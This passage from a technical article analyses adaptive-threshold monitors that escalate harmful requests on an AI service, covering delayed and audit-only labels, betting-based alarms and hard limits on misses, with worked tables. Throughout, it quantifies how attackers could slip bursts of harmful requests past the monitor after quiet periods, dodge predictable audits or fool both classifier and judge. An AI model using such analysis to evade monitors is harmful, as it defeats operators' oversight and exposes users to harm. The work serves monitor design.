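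The last part of the method is a second forecasting model, a scorecaster, which predicts the next score. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead, so the labels arrived four weeks late. During a winter wave, the official forecasts missed the true number in 8 of 10 weeks, and the corrected ones missed it in 3. The scorecaster had learned from errors in other states, which the wave reached at about the same time. An operator could use labels from one service to prepare another for an attack that is spreading. If the scores have no predictable pattern, though, a scorecaster only adds noise, and it made some of the results on Amazon's share price worse.

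Wang and Hyndman extended all three parts to delayed feedback. Their own variant uses the errors of earlier forecasts to predict errors not yet observed. In forecasts of daily electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, up to seven days ahead, the extended version of adaptive conformal inference fell short of its 90% target in many 100-day windows. The PID methods largely avoided this with wider intervals. Their guarantee holds even if the error forecasts are inaccurate, but it still contains the delay term h. Wang and Hyndman warn that costly errors can still occur at times of high demand, even when average coverage is satisfactory.

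### Secret and random thresholds

Keeping the threshold secret makes precise timing harder, but an attacker can still rely on quiet traffic to raise it. Each visible refusal also reveals that the request scored at or above the threshold. Secrecy does not strengthen the bound, which already holds against an attacker who knows everything.

Adding a random amount to the threshold also has a limited effect. Suppose the monitor adds a new random number between −0.1 and 0.1 each round. If an attack begins when the threshold is at its ceiling, and its requests score 0.8, the first 11 are still certain to get through. The monitor may catch any request after that. The slack in the window bound rises from 100.95 to 110.95, because misses remain possible until the underlying threshold has fallen to −0.1.

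Occasionally dropping the threshold to 0 is more useful against long bursts. If the monitor does this in a randomly chosen 5% of rounds, the chance that a run of harmful requests all gets through is at most 32% for 22 requests and 0.4% for 106. This helps most if reviewers stop the whole attack when they see one step of it. It also sends reviewers 5% of all harmless requests, or about 500 a day on a service that receives 10,000. These figures follow from the update rule and assume that the attacker cannot predict the random choice.

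### Why tight limits cause oscillation

A monitor that reacts strongly to recent misses also reacts to chance variation. Gui and colleagues calculate how much this worsens performance when the data are independent draws from one stable source. Their exponent β, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how tight the long-run limit on misses is. After any number of rounds T, the number of misses must be within κT^(1−β) of αT, for a constant κ.

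They compare each method with an ideal rule that knows the source and misses in each round with probability exactly α. They measure the difference by the expected number of rounds in which exactly one of the two misses. This number is at least the sum, over all rounds, of the average distance between the method's chance of a miss and α. A small number therefore implies that the chance of a miss stays close to α in nearly every round.

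Part of a method's shortfall against the ideal rule is unavoidable because the method has to learn the right threshold from past data. This part grows as √T even without a limit on misses. The rest comes from enforcing the limit. The ideal rule's own count of misses varies by chance, by an amount of order √T. If β is below 1/2, the permitted difference grows faster than this variation, so the method rarely has to depart from the ideal rule. If β is above 1/2, the permitted difference grows more slowly, and the method must keep departing from the ideal rule to stay within it. The smallest possible shortfall is of order √T for β up to 1/2 and of order T^β above it.

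The adaptive update exceeds this minimum. If its step size η_t shrinks as t^(−(1−β)), it meets the limit, but its threshold keeps varying around the right value by an amount of order √η_t. For β between 0 and 1, these deviations add up to order T^((1+β)/2). The table shows these rates at one million rounds, with κ and all other constants set to 1.

| β | Permitted difference in misses | Lowest possible cost | Cost of the adaptive update |
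|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15,800 | 1,000 | 7,900 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 0.7 | 63 | 15,800 | 126,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last row corresponds to a constant step. Because the table omits constants, this row shows only that the cost is a fixed share of all rounds. With a constant step, if only harmful requests count and their scores are spread evenly, the chance of a miss typically varies around 5% by about 1.5 percentage points when η = 0.01 and by about 5 points when η = 0.1. An attacker who could follow the threshold could wait until a miss is more likely, even though the traffic has not changed.

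A monitor can avoid some of this penalty because only its limit on too many misses must be tight. Gui and colleagues find that when the limits on too many and too few misses are set separately, the looser one determines the penalty. If the miss rate may fall below its target by order 1/√T, a tight upper limit does not worsen the rate at which the penalty grows. The operator can then aim slightly below 5% to allow for chance. Over a million rounds, a target of 4.91% leaves a margin of about four standard deviations.

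Gui and colleagues also give a method that achieves the lowest possible rate. It uses an ordinary conformal threshold, calculated from all past scores, and intervenes only when the next outcome could break the limit. For a monitor, intervening means escalating the request whatever its score. In 500 simulations, each with 250,000 rounds of stable data and a target miss rate of 10%, the method almost never intervened at β = 0.3. Its total cost was lower than the adaptive update's at all three values of β they compared.

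This stability allows longer bursts of misses. With β = 1/2 and κ = 1/2, the limit at round one million is 500 misses above the target. If an attack with very low scores begins when the monitor is exactly on target, 526 harmful requests in a row get through before the method intervenes. A threshold based on a million past scores hardly moves in that time, whereas the constant step would have ended the burst after 106 requests. Gui and colleagues leave open how to enforce a limit that holds against an adversary while also keeping the chance of a miss near its target when the data drift.

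## Misses that the monitor never learns about

Every bound so far assumes that someone eventually reports each miss to the monitor, even if late. In practice, reviewers mostly look at what the monitor escalates. Unless someone searches for misses among the other requests, the monitor's record will contain none, however many occur.

### When nobody labels what got through

Suppose the operator treats every unlabelled round as a success. Then e_t is 0 in every round, because an escalated request cannot be a miss and the operator counts all the others as harmless. The threshold rises by 0.0005 per request, so it goes from 0.80 to its ceiling of 1 in 400 requests and stays there. Every harmful request that scores below 1 then gets through, but the operator records no misses, so measured coverage is 100% and the window bound still holds for recorded misses.

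Leaving the threshold unchanged after an unlabelled round only slows this down. The labels then come only from escalated requests, none of which is a miss, so each one raises the threshold. If only harmful requests count, every harmful request the monitor catches raises the threshold, until it exceeds the scores of nearly all harmful requests. After that, labels almost stop arriving and the threshold stays where it is.

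Some misses are discovered in other ways, such as when a victim complains. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim noticed first. If complaints reveal one miss in ten and the update counts the other nine as successes, a recorded miss rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 50%. The share discovered also depends on the kind of harm. People who receive insults may report them, but someone who gets help with a weapon has no reason to.

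### What labels on escalated requests can guarantee

If a monitor makes no random choices and sees labels only for the requests it escalates, it would make the same decisions even if every request it let through were harmful, because it would see the same labels. To guarantee at most 125 misses in any 500 requests, it can therefore let through at most 125 requests of any kind. It must escalate at least 375 of every 500, and in the long run at least 95% of all traffic, like the useless rule that escalates nineteen requests in twenty without using their scores.

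Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves a related result for a system that either releases a language model's answer or withholds it, and learns whether the answer was wrong only if it releases it. Proposition 8 concerns procedures that guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the average error among released answers never exceeds α. The system must decide before it knows whether an answer is right, so an adversary can make the first released answer wrong. The average error is then 100%, which violates the guarantee. The probability that the system ever releases an answer can therefore be at most δ.

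Releasing an answer in Kotte's system corresponds to letting a request through, and withholding one corresponds to escalation. Kotte's system learns that an answer was wrong after releasing it, whereas a monitor that gets labels only on escalated requests never learns which harmful requests it let through. The proof still applies, because the first request let through may be harmful whatever the monitor learns later.

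The proof applies only to a guarantee with no slack. A monitor that may exceed its target by 101 misses does not violate its guarantee with the first miss. The proof also doesn't rely on the restriction on labels, so an adversary who reacts to each decision can defeat a fully labelled system in the same way. Kotte's positive result for full labels therefore concerns a different quantity, the average expected error of a fixed threshold over past rounds. Full labels do help against a stream that doesn't react. If every answer is wrong from the start, a fully labelled system can detect this while it is still withholding answers, but Kotte's system cannot detect it until it releases one.

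### Kotte's transfer experiment

Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. In a name-extraction task, for example, thresholds set on news articles were used on social media posts. The tests covered 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a target error rate of 10% among released answers. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of the 16 with a static threshold, and also in 14 with an adaptive threshold at each of seven step sizes. It exceeded the target in none of them when the monitor had full labels.

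The fully labelled monitor achieved this by withholding almost every answer. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new data, so any method that met the target had to withhold at least a third of the answers. The same monitor was useful on easier data. In one test, where a model had to extract structured data, it released 65% of the answers without an error.

The adaptive method's printed update appears to move the threshold in the wrong direction. The system releases answers whose reliability score is at or above the threshold, but the update lowers the threshold after errors, which releases more answers. The same formula would be correct for a suspicion score, where a lower threshold escalates more answers. The results are consistent with this problem, because in 8 runs the method withheld at most 10% of the answers even though 43% to 73% of those it released were wrong. A threshold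 that rose after errors would have withheld far more. The method's 14 failures in 16 runs are therefore weak evidence against adaptive thresholds in general. A separate betting method that saw errors only in released answers also failed in 14 of 16 runs.

### Escalating some requests at random

The argument about escalated requests can fail if the monitor escalates some requests at random. If it escalates a random 1% of all requests, whatever their scores, nobody who fixes the stream in advance can ensure that its harmful requests avoid that 1%.

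Skalse and colleagues build their method on this idea. In each round, the system either makes its own prediction, whose outcome it never learns, or asks for the correct label. Over T rounds, it asks at random in a share T^(−1/3) of them, which is 1% when T is a million. Each label shows how every candidate threshold would have performed in that round. The method keeps a running score for each candidate, which rises by 1 every round. When a label arrives, the method also subtracts the candidate's shortfall in that round, multiplied by 100 in the million-round case because only about one round in a hundred is labelled. It then picks its next threshold at random, strongly favouring those with high scores.

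Their theorem limits this method's regret to about 52,900 with 100 candidate thresholds and a million rounds. Since the most cautious threshold always earns a fixed reward, this limit implies that expected coverage is at least 89.7% for a target of 95%, counting requests for a label as failures. The theorem requires a stream that does not react to the monitor. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing when to ask for labels, for example by asking more often about unusual inputs, cannot improve the worst case.

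In other work on partial labels, the learner usually has more information than a monitor does. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a setting in which the true label appears only if the prediction set contains it, so the learner knows it made an error when the label is missing. For a monitor, a missing label may mean a miss or a harmless request, and harmless requests are usually far more common.

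### Audits

An audit labels a random sample of the requests that the monitor did not escalate. It comes too late to stop a miss, but it can reveal one. If each request has a probability p of being in the sample, the audit samples none of the misses in a burst of b with probability (1 − p)^b. The last column of the table gives the audit rate p needed for a 95% chance of sampling at least one miss.

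| Misses in the burst | No miss sampled, 1% audits | No miss sampled, 5% audits | No miss sampled, 10% audits | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 45% |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 11% |
| 106 | 0.34 | 0.004 | 0.00001 | 2.8% |

Reviewers who audited whole sessions instead of single requests would recognise a burst of misses more easily, but they would be less likely to find one. If all 25 misses belong to one session and reviewers read 1% of sessions, there is a 99% chance that they won't see the burst.

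Audits measure the long-run miss rate well. If each request is audited with probability p, each miss found counts as 1/p misses, or 100 misses when p is 1%. At that rate, if a million requests contain 50,000 misses, the estimated total has a standard deviation of about 2,200, or 0.22 percentage points of the miss rate. The same calculation is nearly useless for a single window. If a window of 500 requests contains 25 misses, the estimate is 0 with probability 78%, 100 with probability 20%, and 200 or more otherwise.

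### Weighting the audited misses

The adaptive update can use audits in the same way. Let o_t be 1 if round t gets a label and 0 otherwise, and let p_t be the probability that it gets one. The update becomes

λ_{t+1} = min(1, λ_t + η(α − e_t) o_t/p_t).

Escalated requests always get a label, so their p_t is 1. For other requests, p_t is the audit rate. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes this form of the update and notes that p_t may depend on earlier events. An operator could therefore audit new accounts more often, as long as the probability is known and never zero.

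On average, the weighted update moves the threshold as far as full labels would. With 1% audits, however, an audited miss lowers it by 0.95 instead of 0.0095. One such miss takes the threshold from its ceiling of 1 to 0.05, where the monitor escalates nearly everything, and returning to the ceiling takes about 1,900 rounds on average. With 5% audits, an audited miss lowers the threshold by 0.19.

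The threshold falls only when an audit catches a miss, so a burst of misses continues until the audit sample includes enough of them. The next table shows how many misses occur in a row when an attack begins with the threshold at its ceiling and labels arrive immediately.

| Score of the harmful requests | All rounds labelled | 5% audits, average | 1% audits, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22 | 40 | 100 |
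| 0.5 | 53 | 60 | 100 |
| 0 | 106 | 120 | 200 |

Burst lengths vary widely around these averages. With 1% audits and a score of 0.8, one burst in twenty lasts for about 300 misses or more.

The window bound also changes, and it now limits only the expected number of misses. One audited miss can take the threshold down to −η(1 − α)/p. The earlier summation then gives an expected number of misses in any fixed window of k requests of at most

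αk + 1/η + (1 − α)/p.

For k = 500, the bound is 144 with 5% audits and 220 with 1% audits, compared with 125.95 when every round gets a label. A smaller step size avoids the jumps in the threshold but weakens the bound. With 1% audits and η = 0.0001, an audited miss moves the threshold by the usual 0.0095, but the slack is about 10,100 misses.

*Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) proves a bound of the same kind for a more general update, which also uses prior knowledge about the scores. The bound limits the expected long-run error and contains the term 1/p_min, where p_min is the lowest labelling probability in any round. The least-audited traffic therefore determines the bound, and if some conversations have no chance of being reviewed, there is no bound. In the paper's experiment, a model located devices in three buildings from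 radio signals and received labels for 50%, 30% and 10% of its predictions, depending on the building. The error rate approached its 10% target over 2,400 rounds. An attacker who could predict the audits would try to avoid them, which the devices in this experiment did not do.

### Adding an automated judge

A second language model could label every request that the monitor lets through, while human audits correct its mistakes. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) combines model and human labels in this way for tests before release. One of its two methods starts with the second model's labels and removes their bias using a weighted sample of human labels.

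Suppose a judge recognises 20 of the 25 misses in a burst. The threshold can then react to those 20 immediately, and the audits only need to correct for the other five. A 1% audit has a 95% chance of sampling none of the five, so the estimate will probably stay at 20, which is much closer to the true 25 than an estimate of 0 would be. Each audited mistake by the judge still moves the threshold by 1, its whole range, but such jumps are rarer if the judge is good.

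The judge adds little if it misses the same harmful requests as the classifier. If an attacker finds a wording that fools both, only the audits can catch the attack. Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the harmful requests they audit, a measured miss rate of 5% means a true rate of 6.25%. Wrongly labelling harmless requests as harmful makes the measured rate too high, and this matters more when harm is rare. If one request in 1,000 is a miss and reviewers wrongly label 1% of harmless requests, about ten of every eleven recorded misses are false.

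### Runs as a warning sign

Once labels exist, an operator can look for bursts directly instead of waiting for the threshold to respond. The length of the longest run of misses is a simple statistic for this. If each of n rounds is a miss independently with probability q, the longest run is roughly

log n / log(1/q).

For a million rounds and q = 0.05, this is 4.6, so the longest run should contain about 4 or 5 misses. It has a 26% chance of reaching five misses and a 1.5% chance of reaching six. A run of ten would be strong evidence that the misses are not independent.

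The run length to expect by chance depends on the actual miss rate, which is usually below the target when every request is counted. At a miss rate of 0.1%, even a run of three misses would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand samples of a million requests. Operators should keep a separate count for each session, as with the counter of consecutive misses.

Measuring how long a run of misses lasts requires a label for every round. If an operator audits 1% of requests, the audited rounds are about 100 apart, so two misses in a row in the audit log may have had 99 harmless requests between them.

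### Tests that bet against the monitor

A sequential test checks the record after every round and raises an alarm when the evidence is strong enough. One family of such tests works like a gambler who bets that the monitor is worse than its target. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each round multiplies it by

1 + 0.5(e_t − 0.05).

A miss therefore multiplies the wealth by 1.475, and any other round multiplies it by 0.975. If the chance of a miss is at most 5% in every round, whatever has happened before, the gambler cannot expect to gain. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 then guarantees that the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm set to sound at 20 thus has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely, however long the monitor runs.

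Eight misses in a row raise the wealth to 22.4, so a burst of eight at the start sets off the alarm. If 500 quiet rounds come first, the wealth falls to about 0.000003, and it takes 41 misses in a row to set off the alarm. After 10,000 quiet rounds, it takes 660. About fifteen quiet rounds cancel one miss, so a long quiet period makes the test tolerate longer bursts later, much as it does with a threshold that has no ceiling.

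A larger bet reacts faster at first. With a bet of 2 instead of 0.5, three misses are enough at the start, but it takes 53 after 500 quiet rounds.

An alarm also doesn't prove that the monitor has broken its windowed guarantee. The test checks whether the chance of a miss stayed at or below 5% in every round, while the constant-step bound allows 106 misses in a row.

### Restarting the test

The operator can prevent the decline by resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Eight misses in a row then always set off the alarm, no matter how long the quiet period before them. But each reset gives the test another chance of a false alarm. If each round independently has a 5% chance of being a miss, the alarm goes off roughly once in 4,000 requests, or more than twice a day on a service that receives 10,000 requests daily. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 10,000 reduces this to roughly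 once in 2.5 million requests, but it then takes 24 misses in a row to set off the alarm.

A third option keeps the lifetime limit on false alarms. The operator starts a new test at every round j, never resets any test, and raises an alarm only when the wealth of a test started at round j reaches 20j(j + 1). The false-alarm probabilities of all these tests then add up to at most 5%.

| Test | Misses in a row after 500 quiet rounds | After 10,000 quiet rounds | False alarms at a miss rate of 5% |
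|---|---|---|---|
| Single test, alarm at 20 | 41 | 660 | At most a 5% chance of ever having one |
| Reset at 1, alarm at 20 | 8 | 8 | About one in 4,000 requests |
| Reset at 1, alarm at 10,000 | 24 | 24 | About one in 2.5 million requests |
| New test every round | 40 | 56 | At most a 5% chance of ever having one |

Near round one million, the last version needs 79 misses in a row to raise an alarm. If the adaptive threshold starts at its ceiling, it would by itself end a burst of requests scoring 0.8 after 22 misses, so only one test in the table, the reset test with an alarm at 20, would warn earlier.

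### Tests with an adjustable bet

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to check which thresholds of a deployed model still meet a target error rate. The method runs one test for each candidate threshold and marks the threshold as unreliable when the test's wealth reaches 1/δ. If no threshold is left, the model needs an update.

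Their bet depends on the recent record. If m is the average loss so far, v its variance and α the target, the bet is

(m − α)/(v + (m − α)²),

with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1/(2α). While the average is below the target, the bet is 0 and the wealth doesn't fall. A long quiet period still delays the alarm, because the average takes time to rise above the target. In the running case, with an alarm at 20, the formula requires 43 misses in a row after 500 quiet rounds, about as many as the fixed bet. If the average covers only the last 50 rounds, 11 misses are enough after a quiet period of any length.

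Timans and colleagues also show theoretically that, for a fixed bet, the worst-case delay grows in proportion to the length of the quiet period before the change. The delay shrinks when the bet is larger or the error rate rises further above the target.

The experiments compared the betting test with a simpler method that raises an alarm when the average loss exceeds the target. In one experiment, an outlier detector for photographs received a gradually increasing share of images from another dataset. The other two used satellite images, in which land use changed over the years, and sensor readings from a ship's turbine as it wore down. The target error rate and the permitted false-alarm rate were both 10%. The table gives average delays in rounds, with one label per round. The percentages are the shares of thresholds with too many false alarms, which was zero for the betting test in all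 three experiments.

| Experiment and rounds averaged | Simple average, delay | Simple average, too many false alarms | Betting test, delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers, whole history | 408 | 4% | 563 |
| Outliers, last 200 | 180 | 4% | 355 |
| Outliers, last 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| Outliers, last 10 | 37 | 73% | 394 |
| Satellite images, last 365 | 137 | 3% | 239 |
| Turbine, last 50 | 146 | 9% | 394 |

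The betting test controlled false alarms but usually took hundreds of rounds to react, partly because the gradual changes at first raised the error rate only slightly above the target. When all images became outliers at once, the betting test needed about 91 rounds and the simple average about 104. Most of that time was a fixed start-up period of 100 rounds in which neither method could raise an alarm. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about bursts of 25 misses.

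The false-alarm limit applies to each threshold separately, so it does not hold for an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold looks best. An adaptive monitor can avoid this problem by testing the record of its actual decisions, because it sets each threshold before the outcome is known.

### Running the tests on audits

All these tests need a label for every round. When only audited requests have labels, the gambler can bet on those and leave the wealth unchanged in between. Kotte proves that skipping rounds keeps the limit on false alarms, as long as the choice of rounds does not depend on their outcomes. The test then checks the miss rate among requests that the monitor let through.

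The alarm becomes much slower. With a bet of 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 20, the test needs eight audited misses in a row. At an audit rate of 1%, that takes 800 misses on average, even if the monitor lets nothing else through. A bet of 10 reduces this to two audited misses at the start, or 200 misses on average, but with that bet each audited harmless request halves the wealth.

No choice of bet can make up for missing labels. With 1% audits, a burst of 25 misses produces two or more audited misses in only about one case in 39, so a test that needs two will detect almost none of these bursts. The operator can detect more by labeling the requests around each audited miss, especially those from the same session. This would uncover the burst in the 22% of cases in which the audit samples at least one of its misses. The operator must exclude the extra labels from the weighted update and the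 audit test, because reviewers chose those requests after seeing a miss, and counting them as random samples would exaggerate the miss rate.

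## The price of ruling these failures out

An operator could try to prevent these failures with a stricter guarantee, but stricter guarantees make the monitor escalate more requests, often regardless of their scores. A monitor can meet the strictest one only by escalating nearly everything.

### Why no monitor can protect every single round

The strictest guarantee would keep the chance of a miss at or below α in every round. Fang proves that no method can do this while giving only informative answers if the data can shift without warning. In Fang's setting, the method predicts a number by giving an interval, which is informative if it is finite.

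Suppose the interval for some round is always finite. Then there is a number K so large that the interval lies between −K and K with a probability of at least 99%. Consider a second data source that is identical in everything the method receives before it produces the interval, but whose next value lies outside the range from −K to K with a probability of at least 99%. The method produces the same interval for both sources, so it almost certainly misses the second source's value. The argument works with any probability below 100% in place of 99%.

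The only safe answer is the whole number line, which is never wrong but contains no information. Fang calls giving this answer abstaining. A monitor abstains when it escalates a request regardless of its score. The same argument applies to monitors because they must decide before they know whether a request is harmful. If a monitor lets through requests with a score of 0.1, the next request with that score may be a new kind of attack, which the monitor will then certainly miss.

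Random choices don't help much. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, points out that on arbitrary data, a method can meet such a guarantee by ignoring the data and returning a random 1 − α share of all possible answers, but cannot return a smaller share on average. The equivalent monitor escalates each request with 95% probability, which is a random version of the useless rule that escalates nineteen requests in every twenty.

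A limit on an average is possible because rounds without a miss leave room for a later one. If the average chance of a miss since the start must never exceed α, Fang shows that a method can give an informative answer in round t only if the earlier chances add up to at most αt − 1, because that answer may be certain to miss. With α = 0.05, the method must abstain in the first 19 rounds, except with the small probability of failure that the guarantee allows. Fang's own method has to estimate the earlier chances from the observed misses, and at 95% confidence it abstains for at least the first 309 rounds.

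### A hard limit on the running total

*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* requires that the actual number of misses after t requests be at most αt on every possible sequence. At α = 0.1, no miss is allowed before the tenth request, so the monitor must escalate the first nine. At α = 0.05, it must escalate the first 19.

The paper's motivating example is a production line where each overlooked fault needs immediate correction. The correction budget starts at zero and gains one unit for every ten parts. Unused units carry over, but the line can't use future ones early. A team that cleans up after requests the monitor missed could face the same constraint.

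A simple guard can be added to any method to enforce the limit on misses. The method makes each decision unless one more miss would break the limit, in which case the guard escalates the request. This works however the traffic changes, as long as each label arrives before the next request.

The limit has no slack, but it still allows the burst of 526 misses described earlier. After 10,000 requests without a miss, the monitor may miss b requests in a row as long as b ≤ 0.05(10,000 + b), so it could miss every request in a window of 500.

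Barrier, one of the paper's methods, would keep bursts much shorter. At round t, it holds the number of unused misses below 4 plus the cube root of t, rounded up. This limit is 26 at round 10,000, so a burst could not exceed 27. When too many unused misses accumulate, Barrier uses some up by giving an empty answer, which is certain to be wrong. There is no reason for a monitor to miss requests on purpose, but it can instead cancel unused misses above a cap c. Any k consecutive requests then contain at most αk + c misses. With c = 5, that is at most 30 misses in 500 requests and 5 in a row.

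### What the hard limit costs on stable data

The paper calculates the minimum extra prediction-set size that the hard running limit requires when the data are independent draws from one source. It compares each method's sets with those of an ideal rule that misses with probability exactly α in every round and has no limit to obey, then adds up the difference in size over all rounds. For a monitor, the rough equivalent is the number of extra escalations. The total depends on when the operator measures it.

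| What the operator measures | Lowest possible growth | At one million rounds, constants set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at one end date, known in advance | log T | 14 |
| Highest expected cost at any date up to T | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| Highest actual cost in each run, found in hindsight and averaged over runs | √T | 1,000 |

These drawbacks remain even if the method is given the distribution of the data and the number of rounds. Even an ideal rule's count of misses varies by chance, and the probability that it stays within the limit for all T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. A method that must always stay within the limit therefore has to depart from the ideal rule.

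The cube root comes from a trade-off between two sources of extra set size. Holding a reserve of L unused misses adds an amount proportional to L, because each unused miss means larger sets somewhere. Chance variation uses up a reserve of this size about once every L² rounds, and preventing this adds roughly T/L² in total. The sum of the two is smallest when L is about T^(1/3). If the end date is known, the method can use up its reserve just before then, which reduces the final extra set size to order log T. But the expected extra set size must then have been at least of order √(T/log T) at some earlier time. The largest extra set size in hindsight grows as √T because choosing the worst moment afterward also selects for chance variation.

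The lower limits apply only when some answers are easier to cover than others. If all sets of the same size are equally likely to contain the answer, the rule that ignores the data is as good as any other, and the extra set size always stays below one full set.

In the paper's simulations with α = 0.05 and 262,144 rounds, the highest expected increase in total set size equaled about 43 full sets for Barrier and 115 for the guard around an ideal threshold. An ordinary set in this model already covers 94% of the range, so replacing one with a full set adds little to the size. The guard's increase corresponds to about 1,850 rounds in which it forces a full set, or 0.7% of the total. That count is a better guide to how many extra reviews a monitor would require.

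A test on California house prices gave a similar result. It used 5,160 observations in random order, a target error rate of 10%, and adaptive conformal inference with a step of 0.005. Without the guard, the method exceeded the running limit in every run, by as many as 12 errors, even though its final error rate was almost exactly 10%. With the guard, it never exceeded the limit, and its intervals were on average 2.9% longer with one prediction model and 4.1% longer with the other. Barrier also stayed within the limit, with slightly shorter intervals than the guarded method.

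The hard limit therefore adds only a small penalty when the data are stable and labels are immediate. In the long run, this penalty can even be smaller than that of a constant step, which grows in proportion to T.

### Why nobody can promise a low cost on arbitrary data

Srinivas asks whether a method can keep its misses few and its intervals short when the data are arbitrary. The benchmark is the shortest fixed interval that would have covered a share 1 − α of the values. If a method's intervals are never more than μ times as long as the benchmark, then on some sequence its misses exceed αT by a factor that grows as log(1/w)/log μ, where w is the smallest interval width that matters. For w = 0.001 and μ = 5, this factor is about 4, up to a constant.

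A method that holds its misses close to αT on every sequence, as the adaptive update does, must therefore give much longer intervals than necessary on some sequences. Although this result concerns intervals rather than alarm thresholds, it suggests why the guarantees for monitors limit misses but not false alarms.

Srinivas also proves that no single method is best for both stable and arbitrary data. Any method that keeps its intervals within a fixed factor of the best one on all sequences makes several times αT misses on some stable source. An operator has to decide how much performance on stable data to give up for protection against an adversary.

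### A strict limit for rolling windows

To limit misses in every recent window, Fang adapts the running-average method so that old misses expire. The new method keeps the average chance of a miss at or below α in every window at once, with a chosen confidence such as 95%. Nobody can observe these chances, so the method uses a certified count, a cautious upper estimate of their sum over the window.

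1. The method adds up the misses in the current window. It then adds two statistical margins, because it calculates the window's total by subtracting the running total at the start from the one at the end, and either may be wrong. If the window contains fewer informative answers than this sum, their number becomes the certified count, since each can add at most one to the total.
2. It sets the nominal error level as adaptive conformal inference does, but from the certified count instead of the actual misses. If the level is zero or below, it abstains.
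3. It then checks what would happen if it gave an informative answer, both with and without a miss. It calculates the certified count for every later window that would contain this round, assuming that it abstains in all rounds afterwards. If any of these counts would exceed α times the length of its window, the method abstains now.
4. When the label arrives, it updates the count of misses and the margins.

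The check in step 3 is necessary because abstaining doesn't always stop the certified count from rising. As the window moves, it may start at a round with a larger margin, which raises the count even though nothing new has gone wrong. A fixed safety reserve could not cover this because the margins keep growing.

### Why fixed windows end in escalating almost everything

Such margins grow at least as fast as √t, while the allowance for a window of fixed length stays the same, so the margins eventually exceed it. From then on, the method can stay within its limit only by counting each informative answer as a certain miss. It can give at most αk of these answers in a window, so it must abstain in at least a share 1 − α of all rounds. A monitor with a window of 500 must then escalate 475 of every 500 requests without using their scores.

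In the running example, the margins use up the allowance almost immediately. With the rolling-window margin from Fang's simulations, each of the two margins is at least 16.4 after the first informative answer. Together they come to at least 32.8, which exceeds the allowance of 25. A window of 10,000 requests has an allowance of 500, which the margins would use up after about 130,000 requests if 2.5% of past rounds were misses. At 10,000 requests a day, that would take 13 days.

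Fang's simulations used the same α, step size and window as the running example. Each of the 500 runs had 10,000 rounds, with shifts after rounds 4,000 and 7,000. For each method, the table gives the highest average chance of a miss reached in a typical run and how often the method abstained.

| Method and window | Highest average chance of a miss | Abstentions before the shifts | Between the shifts | After both shifts |
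|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference, last 500 rounds | 7.5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Rolling method, last 500 rounds | 0.1% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Rolling method, last t^0.9 rounds | 2.1% | 52% | 13% | 10% |
| Rolling method, last half of all rounds | 2.5% | 46% | 9% | 7% |
| Running method, all rounds | 3.9% | 16% | 3% | 3% |

The rolling method with the fixed window also abstained in 96% of rounds when the data never shifted, so the shifts did not cause the high abstention rate. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the 5% target by only a few percentage points, although its worst-case bound allows about 25% in a window of 500. These shifts did not react to the method as an attacker would.

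Fang recommends the running average where a guarantee over the whole history is acceptable, and otherwise windows that grow with time. This keeps abstentions rare but does little against bursts. At round one million, a window of t^0.9 rounds covers about 251,000 requests, or 25 days of traffic, and allows more than 12,500 misses. Fang concludes that a fixed window can give a useful guarantee only if monitoring has an end date.

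An operator can avoid the margins by limiting the number of actual misses instead of their probability. A guard for windows of 500 counts the misses among the last 499 requests and escalates the next request if there are already 25. Every window then contains at most 25 misses, and this requires no statistical estimate. The guard can't distinguish a good monitor from a lucky one, but it limits the misses that cause harm.

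### Comparing the remedies in the running example

The table compares several changes to the running example. The hard limits apply to a monitor whose threshold otherwise stays at its ceiling of 1. The last two columns show how many harmless requests the monitor escalates after a single miss and after its longest run of misses, if no further harmful requests arrive. Both columns are for harmless scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. A good classifier gives most harmless requests low scores, so the adaptive thresholds would cause fewer false alarms than shown.

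| Version of the monitor | Most misses in 500 requests | Longest run of misses | Harmless requests escalated after one miss | After the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 125 | 106 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Step size of 0.1 | 35 | 11 | 1 | 110 |
| α of 0.01 | 105 | 102 | 0.5 | 5,100 |
| Hard running limit, after 10,000 requests without a miss | 500 | 526 | 0 | 13 |
| Hard limit of 25 in any 500 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 475 |
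| Hard limit of 1 in any 20 | 25 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| Hard running limit, reserve capped at 5 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 14 |

**A shorter window** changes nothing by itself, because the adaptive update doesn't use the window length. It helps only if the monitor enforces the limit on misses in each window, and enforcing a strict limit over a short window requires many extra escalations. Suppose 1% of 10,000 daily requests are harmful and the monitor would otherwise miss all 100. To allow at most one miss in any 20 requests, it has to escalate about 1,600 requests a day regardless of their scores. That catches only about 16 of the 100 harmful requests, about as many as reviewers would find by picking 1,600 requests at random.

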